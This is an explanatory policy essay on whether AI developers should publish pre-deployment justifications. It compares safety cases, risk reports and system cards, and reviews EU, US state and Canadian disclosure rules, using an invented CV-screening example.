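# Should AI developers have to publish their pre-deployment justifications?

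## What a pre-deployment justification is

A pre-deployment justification is a written argument that an AI system is safe, fair and lawful enough to use. The developer writes it before releasing the system and supports it with evidence such as test results and a description of the training data. A medical supplier might write one for a diagnostic tool, or a software company for a program that ranks job applicants. Some regulators of other products already use such documents. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, uses evidence submitted by a drug's maker to decide whether the drug may go on sale. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether AI developers should have to write a justification and who should be allowed to read it.

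Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University and Frank Pasquale of Cornell developed the idea in a May 2022 working paper and then in a journal article published online in November 2023. They call the document a justification statement.

### Unlawful until shown otherwise

Policymakers today tend to presume that a company's AI is legal, and they investigate when they suspect wrongdoing. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposes the opposite presumption, which it calls "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess the risks of its own system and certify the result. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would have to ask a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency, for approval, and could not legally market the system until it was approved.

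The later article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023), turns this into a licensing regime, in which a public authority reads the justification statement and decides whether the system may be sold. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination must normally gather the evidence itself, often from a company with far more staff and money, and the tool stays on the market if the regulator can't get that evidence. Under a licensing regime, the developer must produce evidence that the tool does not discriminate before selling it.

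Malgieri and Pasquale trace this to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which makes whoever processes personal data responsible for demonstrating compliance. They read that duty as a rebuttable presumption that automated decisions break the rules. This reading is bold because, as they acknowledge, the GDPR does not require prior approval for high-risk processing. They do have precedents from before the GDPR, when Italian law allowed the processing of sensitive data only with the data protection authority's approval and French law had a similar procedure for some uses of genetic and biometric data.

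Part of their case for acting early comes from Italy, where the data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023. Many people already relied on these products, so a ban could hurt the users it was meant to protect. They cite press coverage of Replika as evidence of users' distress. This evidence is thin, but the dilemma does not depend on it, because a regulator who acts after release has to take away something people already use.

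The article is not quite consistent about which systems the duty would cover. The abstract and conclusion refer to high-risk systems, meaning those with uses that the EU's AI Act singles out, such as hiring and credit scoring. Elsewhere, Malgieri and Pasquale would extend the duty to all AI systems. Either way, they would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and they suggest as one possible trigger a system that more than a million people use or are affected by. Small companies would not be entirely exempt, because a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm.

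To obtain a licence, a provider would have to show that its system meets clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale do not define each requirement separately, so readers have to draw most of the content from their discussion of the GDPR's principles, which match the requirements only loosely in places.

- Security means that the system does not expose people to cyber-attack or endanger their safety.
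- Non-discrimination belongs to what they call fairness, which also rules out manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.
- Accuracy covers the data that go in and also the fitness of the algorithm for its task. They add that an accurate system can still perpetuate injustice, so accuracy alone justifies nothing.
- Appropriateness comes closest to the rules that limit data to a declared purpose. An employer looking for the best candidate has no need to know an applicant's religion or whether she may take maternity leave.
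- Correctability is nearest to the right to contest an automated decision and have a person look at it again.

### Justifying a system and explaining it

The difference between a justification and an explanation is easiest to see in a concrete case. The following one is invented, figures included. A vendor sells a system that screens CVs for large employers, and its justification statement has six entries:

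1. Purpose. The system ranks applications for office jobs so that recruiters know which to read first. It does not reject anyone by itself.
2. Training data. The vendor trained the system on 900,000 applications that 40 employers received between 2017 and 2024, with a record of whom each employer interviewed. It first removed names, photographs and dates of birth.
3. Error rates by group. The system puts 10% of well-qualified applicants under 50 in the bottom half of the ranking, and 16% of those aged 50 or over. The rates for men and women differ by less than one percentage point.
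4. Test method. Two recruiters separately graded 5,000 applications that the system had never processed, and the vendor compared their grades with the ranking.
5. Safeguards. Recruiters read a random sample from the bottom half, any applicant can ask for a human review, and the vendor recalculates the error rates every three months. It encrypts the applications and limits who can open them.
6. Remaining risk. Older applicants still do worse. The vendor argues that the gap is tolerable because recruiters working without the system passed over 22% of well-qualified older applicants.

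Suppose a 57-year-old woman is near the bottom of the ranking and asks why. The vendor might answer that a two-year employment gap and no mention of spreadsheets moved her down. This explanation may be true and complete, but it does not tell her whether a system may lawfully mark people down for employment gaps.

As Malgieri and Pasquale describe it, a justification, unlike an explanation, needs a norm from outside the system and proof that the system meets it. Here the norm would be the law against age discrimination in hiring, and the proof would have to come from the third, fourth and sixth entries. It is debatable whether 16% against 10% meets that norm, but the statement gives readers a specific claim to dispute.

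Justification also has a technical advantage over explanation. A useful explanation identifies the few factors that caused a result and indicates what would have changed it. With deep learning, the method behind most current AI, this can be close to impossible for a single decision. Error rates can be measured without such an explanation, so the vendor can check how its system treats older applicants as a group even if nobody can trace why it ranked one of them 340th.

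Malgieri and Pasquale would still keep explanations, by requiring a developer to show in its justification that the people affected receive meaningful information about how the system works. EU law may already entitle individuals to this information. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the EU's highest court arguably confirmed a right to an explanation of automated decisions in its 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Such a right helps a person facing a particular decision, but it does not oblige the developer to defend the whole system before release.

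Some writers would ask for more than either. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) presents a compliance toolkit in which a team must first justify building an AI system at all. The team defines the problem, identifies the best existing practice, technical or not, and explains what AI would add to it. The CV vendor would have to say why employers should not just train their recruiters better. None of the vendor's six entries addresses that, although a strict licensing authority might raise the question under appropriateness.

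### What Malgieri and Pasquale want published

The call for publication is one sentence in a table comparing the proposed model with the GDPR and the draft AI Act. Under it, the justification process "(or a summary of its results)" should be open to public scrutiny "as an accountability measure" and should "be a basis for periodic reconsideration of risks". The last clause means that the authority or the public would use the published material again later to check whether the risks had changed.

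Because of the words in brackets, a developer could satisfy the proposal as written by publishing either a two-page summary or everything. Malgieri and Pasquale do not specify who would write the summary, how detailed it would have to be or what it could leave out.

In other passages, the justification is meant more specifically for end-users and the intermediaries who inform them. They should learn why a system is not unfair, discriminatory, inaccurate or manipulative, so that they can contest a decision, complain to an authority or go to court. Those uses require detail that a summary might well omit. The 57-year-old applicant could do little with a sentence assuring her that the vendor had tested for bias, but she could do more with the figures for her age group.

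They therefore criticize the European Commission's draft of the AI Act as a "timid" version of their own approach, partly because it did not require public disclosure of the justification statement. The draft kept the technical documentation strictly confidential, so people affected by a system could not use the documentation to challenge it. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, and criticism of the draft may not apply to the law now in force.

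In their section on objections, Malgieri and Pasquale discuss two matters, but not the obvious reply from industry that a full statement would give away commercial secrets. The first is the capacity of regulators. Critics had pointed out that the standards bodies with a large role under the draft Act were not set up to judge civil rights questions. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these bodies would need investment and more powers, and answer that existing institutions may have to adapt until better ones exist.

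The second is free expression. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had claimed a First Amendment free-speech right to gather and analyse data regardless of an Illinois privacy law. In 2021 an Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than courts apply to the most suspect limits on speech. Malgieri and Pasquale conclude that a well-tailored licence might face only that test, and compare such a licence to a parade permit. The comparison helps to defend a limit on what a company may do, but it does not settle whether a state may force a company to publish something, which is a separate question in US law.

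Malgieri and Pasquale mention trade secrecy only in passing, as one of the "brick walls" that Americans run into when they ask what companies do with data about them. They treat it as a public grievance and don't say what a developer could lawfully leave out of its own statement.

### Documents that resemble it

AI developers and regulators already use several documents that overlap with a justification statement, and people who argue about transparency often have different ones in mind.

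The concept closest to a pre-deployment justification is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Its four components are the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an advanced general-purpose model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million, and the argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to do such harm.

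A safety case treats a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, much as Malgieri and Pasquale start by presuming it unlawful. It usually covers less, since it need not address discrimination or the legality of the training data. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do, and critics warn of false assurance. A justification statement could also give false assurance, because its author wants to sell the system.

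*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a proposal from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a risk report as a document that compiles the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company's AI poses, including incidents, broken commitments and cases where the evidence cannot rule a risk out. The report does not have to argue that the AI is safe or reach a verdict. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term for something closer to a justification. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report assesses the overall level of risk and gives the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. These reports are due every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

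The policy that requires those reports is a safety framework, which is a developer's general plan for assessing and managing severe risks across all its models. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A framework contains no findings about any particular model. Even a developer that follows its framework exactly still has to show that doing so makes a given model safe enough.

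A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, summarising tests, results and safeguards. It can contain much of the evidence that a justification would use without linking that evidence to a requirement. A conformity assessment is the check under the EU AI Act that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

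| Document | What it claims | When it is written | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification statement | This system meets set requirements for safety, fairness and lawfulness | Before release | The licensing authority; wider access is in dispute |
| Safety case | This system is safe enough in a stated use | Before a major decision such as release, sometimes with later updates | A reviewer, then the board or regulator that decides |
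| Risk report | The developer's models pose roughly this much risk, on the evidence for and against | At intervals | The public, with redactions, in Anthropic's case |
| System card | These tests gave these results, and the model has these safeguards | At release | Anyone |
| Safety framework | The developer will assess and manage severe risks in this way | In advance of particular models, with revisions | Usually anyone |
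| Conformity assessment | This high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act | Before the system goes on the market | The provider, any outside assessor, and the authorities |

The invented CV vendor would probably produce only the last of these today. Risk reports, system cards and safety frameworks come mainly from developers of large general-purpose models, and the frameworks and risk reports focus on catastrophes. An applicant who wants to know how a hiring tool treats people over 50 would find nothing about that in these documents.

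### Secrets, redactions and three positions

A trade secret is information that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. A training technique that rivals would pay to learn can qualify, but it stops qualifying once the company has described it at a conference. An embarrassing error rate is not a trade secret just because the company wants to hide it; the company would have to show that keeping the figure secret gives it commercial value.

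To redact a document is to remove protected passages before publishing it. Anthropic, for example, redacts its risk reports to protect sensitive details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. The CV vendor might want to black out the names of the 40 employers. Redaction lets a developer publish part of a statement, but it raises the question of who checks what was removed.

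Supporters of a publication duty want the law to require developers to publish the statement, or a version of it, so that people affected by a system can examine and contest the case for using it. Supporters of confidential review want developers to show the full statement only to regulators or vetted assessors, who can study sensitive details without passing them to competitors or criminals. A third group wants developers to publish a summary, risk report or other document instead of the statement.

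## What developers must publish now, and what they do publish

The EU's AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system to write down most of what a justification statement would contain, but not to publish it. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish something about each new frontier model, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. These state laws deal only with catastrophic risks. None of the laws, state or EU, requires a developer to publish its full case for releasing a particular system.

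### The EU's private file

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the Act. The developer must describe how it built the system, what it assumed and which trade-offs it made. It must also record where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled them, and keep dated and signed test reports. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the documentation must also cover the foreseeable risks of discrimination, the measures for human oversight, why the chosen performance metrics suit the system and, in detail, how the developer manages risk.

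The CV vendor would have to put nearly all of its six entries in this file. The file would include the error rates for applicants under and over 50, because Annex IV covers accuracy for specific groups of people. It would also include the vendor's view that the remaining gap is tolerable, because the Act's risk-management rules require a developer to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Very few people would read this documentation. Under the Act, the developer keeps the file for ten years and gives it to national authorities on request. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the developer examines its own documentation and decides whether its system complies, a procedure Annex VI calls internal control. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, are involved mainly with biometric systems. A notified body can demand more evidence, run its own tests and, as a last resort, get access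 to the trained model, but it sends its reasoned decision to the developer, not the public.

Article 78 of the Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 requires everyone who handles such a file on the authorities' behalf to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Malgieri and Pasquale's complaint about confidentiality in the Commission's draft therefore still applies to the final Act.

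### The EU's public register

What the public gets is an entry in an EU database. Article 49 requires developers to register high-risk systems in the listed uses before selling them, and Article 71 opens the database to anyone. The entry for the CV vendor's system would contain:

- the vendor's name and contact details, the product's trade name, and the countries where it is on sale;
- the intended purpose;
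- a "basic and concise description" of the information the system uses and its operating logic;
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- a copy of the EU declaration of conformity;
- the instructions for use.

The declaration of conformity has little value as a justification because it does not have to include test results. In it, the vendor states on its sole responsibility that the system complies with the Act, names any technical standards it relied on, and signs the document.

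The instructions for use are more promising. Under Article 13 they must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. A 57-year-old applicant might therefore find the 16% figure in a public database, if the vendor considered it appropriate to include. The instructions have to help employers run the product properly, but the vendor does not have to argue in them that the product is fair enough to use.

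The register also has gaps. Developers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that only officials can see, and do not supply the instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Developers do not have to register AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register, and include a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. A private employer that buys the CV vendor's product doesn't have to register, so an applicant could look up the product without finding out which companies use it.

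### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of this applies to hiring tools yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

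The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the duty to register. But the duty applies to systems that the postponed part defines as high-risk, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the CV vendor sells its first copy in 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the product without ever writing the file or registering. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their developers have until August 2030 to comply.

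The Omnibus also removed the only requirement in the Act's registration rules to publish reasoning. A developer can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed area, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as a tool that converts CVs into a standard format might. The 2024 text required the developer to register such a system with "a short summary of the grounds" for this conclusion. The developer now only has to state which of the Act's conditions it relies on.

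The recitals to the Omnibus call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and describe the shorter entry as more proportionate. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the developer must still document its assessment. National authorities can ask for that assessment, but the public can't. Outsiders can still find out that a company considers its tool exempt, but they can no longer find out why. Summarizing the finished assessment in a few sentences would have taken a developer very little effort, so the saving seems small compared with that loss.

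The 2024 text already let bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, request the documentation that developers keep under the Act. Under the Omnibus, those requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the developer. The older applicant cannot see the error rates herself, but she could complain to the equality body, which could then read them.

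### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must give its technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. The summary particularly helps copyright holders and does not have to mention safety.

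The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Most large Western developers have signed it, although Meta refused and xAI, the developer of Grok, accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

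A signatory to that chapter writes a model report for the AI Office, the closest thing in current regulation to a justification statement for a frontier model. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed. The office normally gets the report by the time the model is on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and the full one up to 15 business days later.

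Signatories promise to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

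The condition is odd, because the developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary for assessing the risks of its own model. An outside researcher can hardly show that publication is necessary without having seen the assessment. The AI Office could disagree with the developer, but the code's legal weight is modest. The recitals to the Omnibus say that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

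### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, when it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. It must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year.

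Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is a basic product description, including the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card instead of a separate document.

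Other documents go only to the state. Large developers regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this duty as "rolling". Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days, and those reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law.

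Under SB 53, a developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves redactions in advance. A developer must also publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but not when it releases a model. It could comply fully with the law by reporting which tests it ran and what they showed, without arguing that the remaining risk is low enough.

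The law does give the published documents some force. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a few specified kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It doesn't cover discrimination by a hiring tool, however severe.

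New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to the licensing that Malgieri and Pasquale want. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and aligned the text with California's law, including the requirement to publish a report when a model is released. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

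Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and groups their common duties under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows the framework on its website, which the public cannot do.

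More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. The consensus does not cover published justifications for releasing particular models.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada already requires government departments, though not developers, to publish something closer to a justification. Under the federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people. It must then publish the results on a government website.

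The assessment is a long questionnaire. Some answers raise the score, such as those about how serious and reversible the decision's effects are, while precautions such as consultation and bias testing count in the department's favor. The total puts the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including review by outside experts, and the department must publish that review or a plain-language summary of it before the system goes into production.

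One question is whether the algorithm is a trade secret. If the department answers yes, its risk score goes up, and it must still publish the rest. This handles secrecy well, because readers learn that something is hidden and the department accepts a higher rating for hiding it.

The Canadian duty shows that an institution can publish a structured assessment before using a system, but it is weak evidence that private companies could do the same, because government departments have no competitors and already have general duties of openness. The format also limits what readers can learn. They can see from a ticked box that a department has a process for testing bias, but not what the tests found.

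In the United States, the closest federal proposal for ordinary commercial systems is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in 2025 but Congress has not passed. It would require companies to assess the effects of systems that make critical decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission would publish a limited part of that information in a searchable register. Companies would keep the full assessments, much as they keep the technical documentation under the AI Act.

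| Rule | Anyone can read | Officials or assessors can read | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Register entry, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Technical documentation | December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries of framework and model report, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk | Full framework and model report | 2025 |
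| California SB 53 | Framework; report at release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework; report at release | Incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework | Incident reports; company records that auditors examine | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Canada's directive (government departments) | Completed impact assessment; expert review or a summary of it | Supporting records | In force |

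### What developers publish in practice

Before SB 53, publication in the United States depended on companies' promises, which they did not always keep. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available and took about three weeks to publish a model card, a short form of system card. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4, and it published the model card about six weeks later.

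Under SB 53 a large developer could no longer publish six weeks late, at least for a new frontier model. It also could not decide for itself which models count as frontier, because the law sets a computing threshold. A developer could still argue that a release like Google's in March, which the company called experimental, is not a deployment, because the law excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

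The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of openness, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the criteria and the set of companies between the two years, so part of the fall may reflect a stricter test.

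A company could also score well on the index by describing its data and energy use in detail, without giving any reason to think its model is safe. For judging a publication duty, the range of scores is more informative than the average. IBM sells AI to businesses and discloses nearly everything on the list, so a company can evidently disclose that much and stay in the market, though IBM may have fewer secrets worth protecting than a company at the frontier.

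For China there is a count of safety results in particular. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them:

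- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model;
- 9 releases, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch;
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

The other 13 presumably had a disclosure but no result for a particular model. These figures may make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when few developers published safety results, and it weights minor releases the same as flagship models. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Still, only nine results were out by launch for 857 models, so a buyer considering one of these models on its first day would almost never have had a safety result to read, and excluding old and minor models probably wouldn't change that much.

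No similar count exists for American developers, so the Chinese figures cannot show how much difference a legal duty makes. The first public dispute about SB 53 better shows how the documents it requires can be used. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods.

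The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model. Outsiders could not settle it, because the framework was ambiguous about whether the safeguards applied and only the attorney general can enforce the law. To publish a justification for that release, OpenAI would have had to state whether they applied and why, which would at least have made the disagreement public before the model was in use.

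### How detailed a report has to be

SB 53 leaves the amount of detail largely to developers. One company could write that it tests its models for knowledge of biological weapons before release. Another could name the tests, the score that would trigger extra safeguards and the person who decides. Both would have described their approach, but readers could hold only the second company to specific commitments.

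According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53, the level of detail is among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, along with which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on the study, also led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) with Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. That report influenced the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

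Singer and colleagues argue that more detail and less detail each have drawbacks, and that lawmakers can't settle the matter once with a standard length. But their account of the law's purpose suggests a minimum. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to do, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and to "disclose the evidence behind them". A report that names a company's procedures but leaves out the results would produce no such evidence. Adding the results would not help much unless the report also described the tests, since readers couldn't tell whether a model did well because it was safe or because the test was easy.

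California has done less on verification, the other half of the approach. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against copying SB 53 at federal level because "mere transparency is insufficient". The objection is fair up to a point, because SB 53 penalizes false statements but does not assign anyone to look for them.

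California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended going much further, according to the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the agency's recommendations, which the legislature would have to turn into law, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It would also require more openness about AI that develops its own successors.

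If it does, California would be closer to the licensing that Malgieri and Pasquale propose, but developers would not necessarily have to publish their justifications. Independent testers can work entirely from confidential material, and a state that trusts them may see less need for public disclosure.

### What the public still cannot read

After December 2027, anyone could look up the purpose of the CV vendor's newest product, a brief account of its data and logic, and a signed declaration that it complies with the AI Act. The instructions for use would describe the human oversight and might include the error rates for older applicants. The vendor could keep how it tested the system and the make-up of its 900,000 training applications in the private file. It could also withhold its argument that a 16% error rate is tolerable because recruiters working alone did worse, which is the part an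 applicant would most want to dispute. In the United States, none of the three state laws would require the vendor to publish anything.

The public gets more information about frontier models, but only about catastrophic risks. California law requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but not the underlying evidence or an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories of the EU code must make that argument in a report to the AI Office, which receives the full text, while the public may see a summary. A publication duty in the EU would mostly require developers to release documents they already write or soon will, whereas California would first have to require developers to write them.

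## The case for requiring publication

People want developers to publish their justifications for different reasons. Some want applicants, patients and borrowers to be able to challenge the systems that rank or reject them. Others want scientists to check whether a powerful model is safe. Still others doubt that officials will read a company's file critically if nobody else can see it. A reader can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others, and not all of them require a developer to publish the whole document.

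### Giving people reasons they can contest

Malgieri and Pasquale want publication mainly so that the people a system affects can contest it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, support this with an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, is supposed to act for another but has its own interests and is hard to monitor, as when a manager works for distant shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg treat public bodies, and in some contexts private companies, as agents of the public when they use algorithms to make important decisions about people.

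Developers usually defend secrecy by saying that rivals would copy the system and that people would game it to get good results they don't deserve. Both claims can be true, but a developer with a biased or careless system would make them too, so Cofone and Strandburg would not let the developer decide alone. They would first require it to disclose error rates for each type of mistake and each group, because these figures reveal little that a rival or a cheat could use. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, the law would presume that the developer had to disclose more, though the developer could try to rebut this.

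Under that approach, the CV vendor would have to reveal its error rates for older and younger applicants. The 57-year-old could use those rates to demand the vendor's reasons. If the vendor replied that recruiters working alone did worse, she could ask whether those recruiters were a fair comparison. Revealing the rates would not help an unqualified applicant climb the ranking.

Most applicants will never read such a document, and many who tried would not understand it. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) answer a similar objection about computer security by noting that few people understand encryption, yet everyone who shops online benefits because experts can examine it. A union, a journalist or an equality body could likewise read the vendor's statement on an applicant's behalf. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours public disclosure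 in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

Publication also creates a record that others can later use against the company. The California report uses the tobacco and oil industries to show why such a record is needed. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was dangerous, while research they had privately funded confirmed that it was. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. If the law had required these companies to publish their risk assessments, they would have had to reveal the findings or contradict them in a formal document. A company prepared to deceive the public might well have chosen to contradict them, so the report also asks for independent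 verification.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, make a broader, democratic version of the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two had disagreed about SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed. They point out that the leading AI companies all say AI policy should be set democratically, which is impossible if the public doesn't know what the companies are building. They would require developers to publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary, so that scientists and the public could evaluate them.

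Anthropic makes a milder case for legal duties of this kind in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The company argues that published safety frameworks and system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is justified. California now requires publication of much of what those documents contain.

### Transparency washing

An applicant who has read the vendor's error rates still needs someone with the power to act on them. Zalnieriute's *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age* (2021) coined the title term for a focus on openness that distracts from harder questions about what technology companies do and how much power they have, and gives transparency initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook as examples. On this view, requiring publication could do harm by giving companies credit for openness and lawmakers an excuse to do nothing more.

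Some supporters' proposals are vulnerable to the criticism that a developer could publish an alarming document and release the model anyway. Kokotajlo and Ball say that no regulator would have to approve the safety cases they want published. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends transparency partly because it does not tell companies what to do. That also makes a law easier to pass.

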